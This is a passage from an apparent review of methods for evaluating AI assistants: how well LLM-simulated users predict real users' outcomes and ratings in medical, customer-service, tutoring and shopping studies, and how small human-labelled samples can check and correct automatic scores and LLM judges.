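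The people in this study were adults in the United States who were paid to play customers and had no real flight or refund at stake. The researchers also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which people seemed to play the part badly or answer the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject terse or awkward customers, the remaining ones would be more like simulators, and the real gap between simulators and people would be larger than the study measured.

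#### The automatic check and the customers' opinions

τ-bench's automatic check was a poor guide to what customers thought. People judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. In 33% of those that passed, they judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.17 between the check and people's judgements of success. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and the other qualities were almost the same whether the agent passed or failed.

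Part of the disagreement comes from requests that the agent was right to refuse. The survey had a separate option for tasks that the agent couldn't complete because of a policy, if it had explained the policy clearly. When people chose this option, 81% of the conversations passed the check. A customer can truthfully report that they didn't get what they wanted even when the database is correct.

People can also misjudge whether an agent succeeded, because they don't see the database. An agent that says it has changed a booking will satisfy the customer even if it changed the wrong one. But τ-bench has known faults in its tasks and checks, so some of the failures may be errors in the test. The low association means developers need both measures, but it doesn't show that the customers' opinions are the correct ones.

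### Ranking assistants and predicting their scores

Dou and colleagues conclude that simulated users are a practical alternative to human evaluation, while the Sim2Real study warns against treating success with a simulator as evidence of success with people. The results conflict less than these conclusions suggest, because simulated ratings can rise and fall with human ratings without having the same values. SimulatorArena tests whether the ratings move together across nine assistants, while the Sim2Real study tests whether their values match for one agent.

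The Sim2Real study repeated part of its work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the five simulators it tested stayed much the same. But no people talked to that agent, so the study can't show whether simulators would lead a developer choosing between two agents to pick the wrong one, which is the mistake that matters most for them.

*EIBench* (2026) tests how well chatbots help people manage their emotions. Its rankings of chatbots correlated with human rankings at *ρ* = 0.82 when Qwen3-Max played the user and 0.70 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Agreement was good overall, but the two chatbots that people ranked highest were in the middle of both simulators' rankings. The human annotators seemed to value phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which Gemini often used, more than the simulators did.

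Each simulator in *EIBench* also gave a higher score to its own model. Dou and colleagues found no such favouritism in their five raters, so it is not inevitable. A developer can check for it by repeating the comparison with a simulator from a different company. This check is especially important when the simulator and one of the candidates are the same model.

Simulators can also distort a comparison by reacting to the wrong feature of a reply. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared the next messages of real and simulated users after the assistant had either challenged or endorsed their opinion. The main GPT simulator's rate of pushback differed far less between the two cases than real users' did. It mostly objected when the assistant was factually wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Tests that use such a simulator could underestimate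 how much friction a frank assistant causes. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, and a prompt that limited what the main simulator knew restored much of the missing reaction.

A similar prompt failed in the Sim2Real study, where researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. SimulatorArena's profiles probably worked better because they described particular people, whereas this prompt listed human habits for the simulator to perform.

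### Whether more capable models make better simulated users

More capable models are not reliably better at imitating users. In the Sim2Real study, newer GPT models generally had higher index scores, but other companies' models did not follow the same pattern:

| Family | User-Sim Index, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 62.1, GPT-4o 71.2, GPT-5.1 73.5 |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash 74.7, 2.5 Flash 61.9, 3.1 Pro 61.7 |
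| Claude | 3 Haiku 61.8, 3.5 Sonnet 66.0, Opus 4 59.2 |

The best model can also depend on the task. In SimulatorArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a worse simulator than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tutoring (a *ρ* of 0.65 compared with 0.72) but a better one in writing (0.71 compared with 0.60). Capability seems to help more with reading and rating a conversation than with playing the user. For the Gemma models that Naous, Boutilier and colleagues prompted, the correlation with workers' ratings rose with model size, from 0.24 to 0.30 to 0.34.

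Some capable models are hard to steer away from their usual style. *Back in Style* (2026) compared different ways of telling a simulator how a persona speaks. The choice of description affected GPT-5 mini most and had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model's family predicted the size of the effect better than its general capability did, perhaps because each company trains its assistants towards a different style.

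Training a model to play users now looks more promising than it did in the Sim2Real study. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a trained simulator with only 4 billion parameters imitated the course of real conversations better than leading general-purpose models. The gain came mainly from how it exchanged and paced information, since the models were already good at keeping to a persona. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) introduces UserLM-2.0, which produces a conversation that both follows the task and sounds natural in about half of its attempts, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. These results concern behaviour, though, and a simulator that behaves more like a person may not give more human-like ratings. In the Sim2Real study, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to people's survey ratings despite having the least human-like communication style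 of all 31 simulators.

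## Human experiments repeated with simulated users

Some tasks have an outcome that an expert or a program can check, such as whether someone solved a maths problem or chose the right kind of medical care. Researchers can use these tasks to test simulated users without asking anyone for a rating. People first attempt the tasks with an assistant, then simulated users attempt them with the same assistant, and the researchers compare the success rates.

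Some of these studies also give each task directly to the assistant, with no user involved. This way of predicting how people will do takes less computation, so a simulated user is worth the extra computation only if it predicts their results better. Researchers also compare results task by task, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### The Oxford medical study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 people in the UK act out medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

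Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

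The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It talked to each of the three assistants ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations, and answered the same two questions as the human participants.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
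|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Simulated patients did as well as the models alone at choosing the level of care, so the simulation missed the drop in accuracy that occurred with people. It reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy at identifying conditions.

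The simulation would also have misled a developer about whether the assistants were useful. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with an assistant, which implies that the control group's success rate was at most about 48%. The simulated patients succeeded 60.7% of the time, so comparing them with the control group would suggest that the assistants help people work out what is wrong, when real people did worse with them.

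### All-or-nothing results

The simulated patients' results also varied much less than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Ten conversations with the same simulator and scenario therefore gave little more information than one.

Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line across scenarios to predict people's accuracy from simulated patients' accuracy. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did about 3 points better on average. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, in the same order.

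Bean and colleagues describe the simulated results for the level of care as only weakly predictive. But a small slope doesn't imply a weak correlation, and the slope is small when simulated patients' results are all-or-nothing. Suppose simulated patients score 0% on half of the scenarios and 100% on the rest, while people score 30% and 60%. The slope of human scores against simulated scores is only 0.3, although the simulation has identified the harder scenarios perfectly and the correlation is 1.

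The correlation can be estimated from a slope and its margin of error:

*t* = slope / standard error

*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

For GPT-4o, the slope of 0.33 has a 95% margin of 0.25. With *n* = 10 scenarios, this gives a standard error of about 0.108, so *t* ≈ 3.05 and the correlation is *r* ≈ 0.73. The same calculation gives correlations of about 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. The simulation may therefore have predicted fairly well which scenarios people would find hard, even though its success rates were wrong. This is very uncertain with only ten scenarios. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the GPT-4o correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93.

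For naming conditions, the estimated correlations are about 0 for GPT-4o and Command R+ and −0.43 for Llama 3, so there is no sign that the simulation could identify which scenarios were harder.

The study tested only one simulator, with a short prompt and no profiles of different patients. The assistants it used date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The results are good evidence against this kind of simulation, but a more varied set of simulated patients might do better.

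### ChatBench and the model on its own

ChatBench, by Chang and colleagues, has far more tasks. Its 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning come from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. People answered some on their own and others with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4o simulator on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. They compared it with the same simulator before fine-tuning, the prompted simulator from IQA-EVAL, and two tests of the assistant alone. In the letter-only test, the assistant had to reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and the options and could answer in any form, and GPT-4o extracted its choice.

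The table compares each method's accuracy on each question with real users' accuracy. It includes only questions that at least five people answered with the assistant, which left 132 for GPT-4o and 124 for Llama. The error is the mean absolute error in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-4o: *r* | GPT-4o: error | Llama: *r* | Llama: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, letter only | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
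| Assistant alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL simulator | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

The prompted simulator correlated less strongly with real users' accuracy than the free-text test did, especially for Llama (0.39 compared with 0.61). A developer could have better predicted which questions users would get wrong by giving the assistant each question directly than by simulating a conversation.

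The comparison slightly favours the free-text test, because its accuracy on each question is an average over 50 answers, while each simulator had only ten conversations per question. More conversations would probably have raised the simulators' correlations somewhat.

Fine-tuning made the simulator better than the free-text test, with a larger gain for GPT-4o than for Llama. The correlation was 0.14 higher for GPT-4o but only 0.04 higher for Llama, and with 124 questions the Llama difference could easily be due to chance. The error was 5 points lower for GPT-4o and 3 points lower for Llama.

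Much of the remaining error may be noise. In ChatBench, roughly eight people and ten simulated users attempted each question. If the true success rate on a question is 70%, the two observed success rates would differ by about 17 points on average, even with a perfect simulator. If the true rate is 90%, they would differ by about 11 points. An error of 15 points is therefore less bad than it seems, and the study would need more people per question to show how much of it comes from the simulator.

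Chang and colleagues also fitted a simple formula that predicts users' accuracy from how often people answer the question correctly on their own and how often the assistant does. Its predictions correlated with real results at 0.63 when people could use the assistant immediately, and at 0.55 when they had to try the question alone first. These figures may be slightly too high if the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same questions, and the method needs data from people working alone. But the results suggest that much of a good simulator's accuracy comes from predicting how hard each question is.

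Correlations across questions also don't show whether a simulator can compare assistants, because a simulator could have a correlation of 0.65 with users' accuracy for each assistant and still get the gap between them wrong. GPT-4o's free-text accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's on average, but with real users the gap shrank to 5 to 9 points. A developer who saw the smaller gap might reasonably choose the cheaper model.

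The fine-tuned simulator also has a practical drawback, since training it requires a large human study. The test questions were new, but the subjects, the assistants and the participant pool were the same as in training. Its accuracy with a new assistant or a different kind of task is unknown.

### Different simulators and different customers

*Lost in Simulation* studied customer service using τ-bench's retail tasks and its automatic check of the outcome. GPT-4o was always the agent, and four different models played the customer on all 115 tasks.

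| Model playing the customer | GPT-4o's success rate as the agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent's score changed by up to 9 points when a different model simulated the user. If a developer tested an old agent with Sonnet 3.7 as the user and a new agent with Sonnet 4.5, the new agent could seem clearly better even if it wasn't. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or had already seen the tasks in its training data.

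The study also compared simulated customers with different groups of people. In the United States, it recruited white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants reported their own race and dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of those with AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers, compared with 15.1 points for the United States overall.

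Simulated success rates averaged 50% for both groups, so they did not show the serious problem of the agent's lower success with real AAVE speakers. This lower success explains much of the difference in calibration, because a calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between the overall simulated and real success rates. That gap was about 11 points for AAVE speakers and less than 1 for the other group, whose average the simulation happened to match.

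The gap in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But because they recruited by race and dialect together, the study can't show that dialect itself caused the failures. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group.

For people aged 18 to 34, the study also covered three other countries:

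| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| United States, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

These differences are less certain. Each group had about 40 people who did four tasks each, which gives about 27 conversations at each of the six difficulty levels. With so few conversations, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 8 points by chance. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

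The researchers tried to improve the simulation by changing its prompt. Telling the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and a city from the participants' country reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria.

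Some of these changes are probably noise, because five runs are too few to determine a task's level of difficulty reliably. After the change in politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times out of four even if the researchers repeated the five runs with the same prompt.

### Patients, shoppers and students

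Studies of other tasks have found closer agreement, mostly on how conversations go rather than how they end. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines outpatient referral in China, where patients have to choose a hospital department themselves. In the study, a "doctor" model questions a simulated patient and recommends a department.

To check the simulated patients, the researchers had three physicians play patients in 30 cases, with GPT-4o as the doctor. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-2.5-Chat then played patients under the same rules. The researchers compared the length, confidence and coherence of the patients' replies, and the number of turns before a referral. GPT-4o was closer to the physicians than DeepSeek-2.5-Chat on all four measures.

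The paper doesn't report whether the doctor model chose the right department equally often with physicians playing the patient and with simulated patients, so the comparison doesn't show agreement on outcomes. Physicians are also unusual patients, because they know which symptoms matter. More encouragingly for developers, replacing GPT-4o with a DeepSeek model as the patient left the ranking of doctor models broadly the same, though some accuracy figures changed. Both models could still differ from real patients in the same way.

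Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tested simulated shoppers with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Forty people each did two tasks, such as finding a monitor for up to $400 or an outfit for a summer wedding. The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person, including their habits and personality, and had it repeat the tasks on Amazon's website.

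The simulated shoppers' decisions to buy or not matched people's with an F1 of 0.9, but all the human participants bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1. Only 1.3% of the pairs chose the same product. That figure is hard to interpret too, because two people with the same task would often choose different products.

Comparisons of behaviour are more informative. People and simulated shoppers sent about the same number of messages per session (1.9 and 2.1), but simulated shoppers clicked on more recommended products (1.9 compared with 1.2) and more of the assistant's suggested questions (0.78 compared with 0.13). The similarity between their sequences of actions and people's was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

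The simulated shoppers' survey ratings of Rufus mostly didn't differ significantly from people's, though a study of 40 people could miss moderate differences. In written comments, people complained about seeing clothes for the wrong gender or fewer options than in an ordinary search, but simulated shoppers rarely complained. A developer could have used the simulated shoppers to confirm that Rufus was efficient, but would have missed problems that annoyed customers.

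*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats between human maths tutors and middle-school students. At each point in a chat, a simulator wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with the student's actual message. The table shows how often the two messages were of the same kind (such as an answer or a request for help), how often their answers were both right or both wrong, and, when the student made a mistake, how often the simulator made the same one.

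| Simulator | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of the student's behaviour in the same chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The prompted simulator's 59% in the second column is less useful than it seems, because the simulator and the real students both mostly gave right answers. Their answers often matched even though the simulator couldn't predict who would struggle. Fine-tuning made a small model better than GPT-4.1 at imitating students, but the small model still almost never made the same mistake as the student.

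Reproducing a student's exact mistake is a demanding standard, since the same student might make a different one on another day. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score. But a tutor has to recognise and correct mistakes, so a test in which simulated students make few realistic mistakes could miss a serious weakness in the tutor.

Two smaller experiments had mixed results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied how people talk to an AI assistant about the board game Othello. Asking for a solution usually led the assistant to give the correct move, with both people and simulated players. The assistant was less likely to give the correct move when people thought aloud, but more likely to when simulated players did.

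Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested programs that learn a person's preferred writing style. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth when GPT-4o replaced 30 people, but they present this as a case study, not a general conclusion about simulation.

### Why the outcomes differ

#### Missing information

Real users often leave out information the assistant needs. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later. In one conversation about gallstones, the person never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Across all the human conversations, the assistants mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 94.9% when they received the whole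 scenario.

ChatBench shows the same problem. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these users had asked something different from the original question, often leaving out a crucial detail.

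A simulated user has the whole task in its prompt and tends to pass on more of it than a person does. The Sim2Real study also found this in customer service, and in the Othello experiment, simulated players were more likely than people to give exact board positions. The assistant then receives a task much closer to the one it gets when tested alone, which may explain why simulated patients chose the right level of care as often as the models did alone.

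#### Knowledge the user shouldn't have

In the Oxford study, the assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore barely better at identifying the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the assistants' suggestions.

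The simulated patients, like the simulated users in IQA-EVAL, had too much knowledge to be realistic. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the scenarios directly, so it could probably recognise a correct suggestion far more often than a real patient could.

People can also do better than a simulator might suggest. Some users reached the right answer on questions that the assistant alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of those cases, the assistant had given them the right answer, perhaps because of how the users worded the question. With Llama-3.1-8b, users were more accurate than the assistant alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. Making simulated users clumsier would therefore not be enough to match real results.

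#### Too little variety

The rice example shows how a lack of variety can produce all-or-nothing results. Suppose an assistant gives the right advice only if the user says when the rice came off the heat, and 60% of people mention this. Its success rate will be 60% with people, 100% with a simulator that always mentions the time, and 0% with one that never does. Running either simulator a thousand times won't bring the result closer to 60%.

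Simulated shoppers also varied less than people. Duplicates made up 45% of their product choices, compared with 23% of people's. Scarlatos and colleagues found that some real students wrote very little, some wrote a lot and some seemed helpless throughout, whereas simulated students all responded in much the same way. Fine-tuning didn't solve this, and it made the messages too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with 4.1 for real students. A simulator prompted with an example chat averaged 10.9 words.

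#### Different causes of failure

Even when success rates are similar, the failures can have different causes. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for task difficulty, and assesses who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
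| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

A developer who studied only the failures with simulated users would probably focus on the agent's own mistakes. The failures with human users suggest a different priority, such as having the agent confirm what the customer wants before changing an order.

### People who play a part

The human results are limited too, because most participants were also playing a role. In the Oxford study, people read about symptoms they didn't have. A real patient with gallstones can feel where the pain is and answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. They would also be more worried, which could make them describe their symptoms more carefully or less clearly. So the gap between simulated and real patients could be larger or smaller than the study found.

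In *Lost in Simulation*, most failures in conversations with human customers were the customer's fault, but these customers were following written instructions about orders they had never placed. One task asked them to try splitting a payment between two cards, then to consider three other ways to reduce the cost, in a fixed order. Someone who skipped a step would fail the automatic check, whereas a real customer knows what they want and can change their mind. Some of the calibration error may therefore come from people misreading instructions that a language model follows easily.

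Participants' incentives can also affect the results. ChatBench's participants answered 13 questions in a row and may have cared less about the answers than someone with a real problem. The shoppers only had to put a product in their basket to show that they intended to buy it, which may be why they all found something.

Researchers often rely on role-play because real conversations are private. For this reason, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors who play patients in medical training, though it acknowledges that the actors are an imperfect standard.

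Scarlatos and colleagues avoided role-play by using recorded chats with real students who were trying to solve problems. But the tutor's messages in a recorded chat are fixed. If the student wrote "12" and the simulator writes "15", the tutor's next message is still a reply to "12". The researchers can therefore check each simulated message, but they can't see how the lesson would have ended.

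## Checking and correcting automatic scores with a small human sample

Few developers can have people label every answer, but many can have them label a hundred or so. Developers can use a sample of that size to check whether an automatic score is reliable, choose between scores, and correct a biased average.

Researchers who use LLM judges often don't check them against human judgements. Of the 3,334 text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues examined, 679 used an LLM judge, but only 254 of those (37%) compared its judgements with people's. The cost of human evaluation is only part of the explanation, because another 179 papers had both an LLM judge and human evaluation but didn't compare them. In 76% of these 179 papers, the judge and the people had assessed at least one of the same criteria.

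The published comparisons show uneven agreement. In 70 papers that people read in full, the judges' median correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality, but about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence. These figures may overstate agreement, since researchers can leave out disappointing comparisons.

The survey did not count how often researchers check older scores such as BLEU. However, it found that in a sample of 50 papers, only 21% to 36% of mentions of an automatic score made clear which quality the score was supposed to measure. Without that information, it is unclear which human label to compare the score with.

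### Choosing and weighting scores

The simplest use of labelled answers is to compute several automatic scores for them and keep the one that correlates best with the labels. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, automated a more elaborate version that combines several scores:

1. **Generate.** A language model uses the task description and the human feedback to write 17 LLM judges. Ten assess a single criterion, five follow a detailed scoring guide, one has labelled examples in its prompt, and one has a prompt that a program has optimised.
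2. **Retrieve.** A search program and a language model read short descriptions of these judges and of 48 published scores, then select the 30 that best suit the task.
3. **Regress.** The program computes all 30 scores for the labelled answers and gives each score a weight. It keeps the five with the largest weights, recalculates the weights and removes any generated judge whose weight is negative.

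The weights come from partial least squares, a form of regression. The program first converts each score to standard deviations above or below its average, then makes each weight proportional to that score's correlation with the labels. If two scores have correlations of 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.8 and 0.6, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1. An answer that is one standard deviation above average on the first score and half a standard deviation below average on the second gets a combined score of 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

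Ordinary regression also accounts for overlap between scores, but it becomes unstable when there are almost as many scores as labelled answers. Partial least squares works better with so few labels, though it will treat two nearly identical scores as separate evidence.

The table gives Kendall's *τ* with human labels for a single LLM judge and for AutoMetrics, with two different models doing the judging.

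| Task and human label | Qwen3-32B: single judge | Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics | GPT-4o-mini: single judge | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, rated 1 to 100 | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot helpfulness, rated 1 to 5 | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or rejected | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
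| Travel plans, rated 1 to 5 | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics beat the single judge in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the gains are small. On chatbot helpfulness, the best published score alone reached 0.327. The absolute correlations are also modest. With few ties, a *τ* of 0.316 means AutoMetrics orders about 66% of pairs of simplified sentences the same way people do.

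The failure on travel plans probably comes from having only 37 labelled examples. With so few labels, a useless score would typically correlate with them by about 0.17 in either direction by chance, and the best of 30 independent useless scores would reach about 0.34. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at about 80 labels on three larger datasets. With fewer labels than that, they advise using only the generated judges, which were less likely to match the labels by chance.

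A developer who changes the model behind the judges should also repeat the whole procedure, because judges written for one model worked less well with another.

Ryan and colleagues also tested what happens when a program optimises an agent for a high AutoMetrics score. They fitted the score to τ-bench's automatic check on 25 airline tasks, then used it to improve the agent's instructions. The agent's success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the program optimised for the check itself. The four-point difference is well within the noise, but the score remained useful under this amount of optimisation. Because the labels came from a program, the experiment doesn't show that a score fitted to human ratings would remain as useful.

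Labels can also help a developer decide which judge to trust on a particular answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict whether a judge's score will be close to an expert's. This method needs expert scores for every combination of judge, task and criterion, so it suits developers who evaluate the same kind of answer repeatedly.

### Correcting an average

A score that ranks answers well can still have the wrong average. Suppose an automatic score averages 0.80 over 1,000 answers from a new model, and the developer wants to know what share of the model's answers people would accept. People label a separate random sample of 100 answers and accept 70 of them. On those 100 answers, the automatic score averages 0.79, which is 0.09 too high. The developer can apply the same correction to the large set:

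corrected average = 0.80 + (0.70 − 0.79) = 0.71

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that using the human labels alone gives an imprecise estimate and using the automatic scores alone gives a biased one. The corrected average is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the automatic scores are, because the labelled sample measures their average error.

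But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with an inaccurate score, the basic correction can be worse than ignoring the score altogether. The remedy is to give the score a weight, *λ*:

corrected average = 0.70 + *λ* × (0.80 − 0.79)

With *λ* = 0, the developer uses only the human labels, and with *λ* = 1, the result is the basic correction. The best value depends on how well the score correlates with the labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for the variance that remains with the best *λ*, as a share of the variance with human labels alone:

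remaining variance = 1 − *ρ*²*N* / (*N* + *n*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between scores and labels on single answers, *n* is the number of labelled answers and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. The table applies this to the example. The column for the basic correction assumes that the scores and labels are equally spread out.

| *ρ* | Variance with basic correction | Variance with best *λ* | Human labels needed for the same precision without the score |
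|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 130% | 85% | 117 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 42% | 239 |

With 100 human labels alone, the 95% confidence interval is about 9.0 percentage points either side of the estimate. Adding the automatic score narrows this to 8.3 points at *ρ* = 0.4 and 5.8 points at *ρ* = 0.8. Scoring more unlabelled answers would hardly help, since even an infinite number would leave 84% and 36% of the variance from human labels alone, respectively.

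Because the formula squares the correlation, scores that correlate weakly with human ratings barely reduce the variance. A correlation of 0.10, typical of similarity scores on chatbot replies, leaves 99% of it. SemScore's correlation of 0.97 can't be used here because it was calculated from averages for 12 models, not from individual answers. For simulated users, the best profiles in SimulatorArena had correlations of about 0.35 with real users' ratings of single conversations, which would leave about 88% of the variance.

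Even a judge that often agrees with people can save fewer human labels than one might expect. Suppose people accept 70% of answers, and an LLM judge passes 90% of the acceptable answers and fails 80% of the others. The judge is right 87% of the time, but its correlation with the human labels is only 0.69. In the example, using this judge leaves 56% of the variance, which is about the same reduction as 78 extra human labels would give.

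When a developer compares two models on the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the models' automatic scores on each question and the difference in their human ratings. Chen and colleagues note that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation on single answers. For example, a score that mainly reflects how hard each question is could correlate well with human ratings of single answers but be useless for deciding which model gave the better answer.

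The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the developer wants to know about. If people label only the answers that users complained about, the correction will be wrong. A correction calculated from an old model's answers may also be wrong for a new model, because automatic scores are more inflated for some models than for others.

The standard formulas also require the labelled answers to be independent. Ten replies from one conversation contain less information than ten from different conversations. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to answers grouped in this way. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers a different case, in which an evaluator uses earlier results to decide which two models people should compare next.

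The guarantee that a tuned *λ* is never worse than using the human labels alone holds only for large samples. With a few dozen labels, the estimate of *λ* is unreliable. The correction also does not identify which answers were scored incorrectly, or remove any bias in the human labels.

### Whether a judge can replace a person

A developer may instead want to know whether an LLM judge is good enough to use in place of a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 answers:

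1. Set aside one annotator.
2. For each answer, check whether the LLM's label or that annotator's label agrees better with the remaining annotators' labels.
3. Test whether the LLM does at least nearly as well as the annotator, allowing for a margin, *ε*.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

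The margin is there because people cost more than a language model. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

The choice of margin can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 answers, the LLM agrees better with the other annotators 15 times, the person agrees better 20 times, and they tie on the rest. The person is ahead by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. With a margin of 0.2, the LLM passes (*p* ≈ 0.007). With a margin of 0.1, it fails (*p* ≈ 0.20). Passing therefore means that the LLM is an acceptable substitute under the chosen margin, not that it is as good as a person.

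Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations, which is very close to what developers want a judge to do. GPT-4o agreed with the experts' majority choice 68% of the time but did not pass against any individual expert. The models are now old, so these results are more useful as a demonstration of the test than as a guide to current judges.

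When annotators disagree a lot, even a good judge will probably fail, because their labels are too noisy to show who agrees with them better. Calderon and colleagues consider such a failure useful because it can be a sign of unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators.

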